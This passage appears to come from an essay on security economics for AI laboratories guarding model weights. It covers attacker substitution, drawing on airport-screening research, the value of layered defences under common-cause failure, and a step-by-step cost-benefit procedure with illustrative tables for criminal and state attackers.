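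Terrorism researchers have studied substitution for longer. US airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings dropped sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch from hijackings to other complicated attacks as one for one. An earlier study by the economist William Landes looked only at hijackings, so it found the fall but not the substitution.

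CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports a pooled analysis of five studies of airport screening. The analysis found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no statistically significant change overall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they probably count many of the same incidents and provide weaker evidence than five independent studies would. Other things besides screening changed in 1973, including a US agreement with Cuba on hijackers.

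Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, describe a case more like that of a guarded building. After the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks on embassy grounds fell and attacks on diplomats outside them rose. They also note that the kidnappings that replaced hijackings in the 1970s caused more casualties. Hijackers later got past metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles that they said held flammable liquid.

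Substitution means each control achieves less than it promises, but it may still be a reason to spend more. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds the attacker's choices to the standard formula for security budgets, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In the resulting model, the best level of spending is generally much higher, and it can jump suddenly as a system's initial weakness changes. One would expect such jumps under the weakest-link rule, because half-closing the cheapest route may achieve nothing while closing it completely may achieve a lot.

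### Another victim or another route

A defender benefits when an attacker switches to another victim. Böhme and Moore describe spammers who gather at the most careless internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. The provider that cleans up is better off, even if the total amount of spam stays the same. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler likewise report that terrorist groups may move from well-protected countries to less protected ones.

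An attacker who switches to another route is still attacking the same victim. Criminals who can't get past a hardware key may steal a session token instead, and the company still loses its data. Whether it helps to make attackers switch can depend on whose losses count. Metal detectors clearly helped airlines, but the studies don't show a clear benefit across all possible victims of terrorism.

Suppose a firm has four separate weaknesses, and an attacker who tries any one of them has a 30 per cent chance of success. The firm then eliminates one of them, phishing.

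| Attacker | Chance of success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal who only uses phishing and then tries another firm | 30% | 0% |
| A state that tries all four routes | 76% | 66% |

Phishing protection lowers the chance of a break-in by 30 percentage points against the criminal but only 10 against the state. A test that switches the protection on and off would show the 30-point reduction, because the testers don't try another method when phishing fails. A buyer worried about a state should therefore ask what the attacker would try next, and subtract the chance that it works from the measured reduction.

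A state that wants one particular laboratory's weights can only switch routes.

### How many layers

The weakest-link rule applies when an attacker can choose among alternative routes. If the attacker must instead get through several defences one after another, each one multiplies the difficulty. If four independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, 1 in 10,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

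Now add a 2 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all four. The share that gets through is then about 2 per cent, or 200 times as many attacks. These are the results for the numbers of layers that RAND recommends:

| Layers, each stopping 90% | Gets through if layers fail separately | With a 2% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1 in 100 | 2.98% |
| 4 (SL4) | 1 in 10,000 | 2.01% |
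| 8 (SL5) | 1 in 100 million | 2.00% |

Going from two layers to four lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds by about one percentage point, and going from four to eight lowers it by about a hundredth of a point. With a $1 billion loss and one serious attempt a year, a fifth layer would be worth about $88,000 a year, and halving the chance of the common-cause failure would be worth about $10 million a year.

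Adding layers helps more when each layer is weaker. If a state can defeat each layer half the time, as the section on isolation assumed, it takes six layers to bring the chance that they all fail independently below 2 per cent. This is the argument for RAND's eight layers.

A laboratory can check for common causes of failure by writing down, for each layer, who can switch it off, who supplies it and what it depends on. If the same administrators can switch off MFA, allowlisting and EDR from their desks, and only two engineers standing in the server room can change the fourth layer, an outbound cap built into a hardware device, the laboratory effectively has two layers. Suppliers can also be a common cause, since one infected update like SolarWinds' can get past patching, allowlisting and EDR together.

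The fixes are often cheap. The laboratory can give each layer its own administrators, require a second person for changes, and avoid buying two layers from one company.

### A procedure for stopping

A laboratory can combine the weakest-link rule with the benefit formula in five steps, and should go through them separately for each kind of attacker:

1. List every route to the weights, including suppliers, partners and people.
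2. Estimate what each route would cost this attacker, allowing for failed attempts.
3. Take the route that is cheapest for the attacker, and find the control that closes it, or raises its price past the next route's, at the lowest full cost.
4. Estimate the benefit, assuming that the attacker moves to the next-cheapest route. Buy the control if the benefit exceeds its full cost.
5. Update the list and repeat until a purchase fails the test in step 4.

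Before it stops buying controls, the team should also evaluate the next two or three purchases together. If two routes cost the attacker about the same, closing only one achieves almost nothing, but closing both may be well worth the money.

The costs in step 2 are guesses. If the team thinks a software attack would cost between $200,000 and $5 million and an insider between $500,000 and $2 million, it can't tell which is cheaper. Against criminals, it can fix one and watch what happens, as in Böhme and Moore's model. Against a state, it should treat the two as tied and fix both.

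### Running it for criminals

The example below assumes a laboratory of 2,000 people facing outside gangs. A theft costs the laboratory $5 million, and a gang can make about $500,000 from it. All figures are illustrative.

| Gangs' cheapest route | Cost to a gang | Control | Full cost per year | Expected thefts per year | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account without MFA | $5,000 | MFA on every account and strict help-desk checks | $200,000 | 0.5 to 0.3 | $1 million |
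| An old VPN device | $30,000 | A hosted replacement | $150,000 | 0.3 to 0.2 | $500,000 |
| A forgotten copy | $50,000 | Half an engineer to find and delete copies | $100,000 | 0.2 to 0.01 | $950,000 |
| A bribed employee | $1 million | The cheaper insider controls | $1.1 million | 0.01 to 0 | $50,000 |

The laboratory buys the first three controls for $450,000 a year and does not buy the fourth. With those three in place, the cheapest route costs a gang twice what it could make, so few gangs would try. Deleting the forgotten copy has the best return in the table, $9.50 per dollar, but only after the first two purchases. As long as a gang can exploit an account without MFA for $5,000, a gang that knows its options has no reason to look for the copy.

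The table leaves out disgruntled employees, who need no bribe and already have access. This threat needs its own list of controls, and the cheaper insider controls paid for themselves in the earlier calculation for it.

### Running it for a state

The same laboratory now repeats the steps for a state attacker that makes one serious attempt a year. The laboratory already has the controls it bought against criminals, so their cost doesn't count again. The control costs come from the earlier sections, with the higher figure used where there was a range. The attacker's costs and chances of success are again illustrative.

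| State's cheapest route | Cost to the state | Control | Full cost, first year | State's chance of success | Benefit if the loss is $1 billion | Benefit if it is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A zero-day it already has | $100,000 | Locked-down laptops and an outbound cap | $1.9 million | 60% to 45% | $150 million | $15 million |
| A recruited employee | $1 million | The whole insider programme | $4.9 million | 45% to 35% | $100 million | $10 million |
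| A break-in at a cloud company | $3 million | Confidential computing | $8 million | 35% to 30% | $50 million | $5 million |
| A long campaign against the research network | $10 million | Isolation, with a one-month delay to a new model | $276 million | 30% to 20% | $100 million | $10 million |

A state attacker can afford every route on the list. Its chance of success falls because each new route is slower or more likely to expose the operation than the one before.

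If the loss at stake is $1 billion, the laboratory buys the first three controls for about $15 million and stops before isolation. If it can avoid the delay, isolation costs $26 million and easily passes the test. If the loss at stake is $100 million, the laboratory stops after the insider programme, and isolation fails the test even without the delay.

An error in the estimated chances has the same effect as an error in the loss. If each control lowers the state's chance of success by only a tenth as much as the table assumes, the benefits shrink to those in the last column and the laboratory should stop buying at the same point. The first two purchases are therefore still worth making if either estimate is ten times too high, but not if both are. Confidential computing is worth buying only if the error is no more than about sixfold, so the laboratory should put more effort into checking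 that estimate before it pays.
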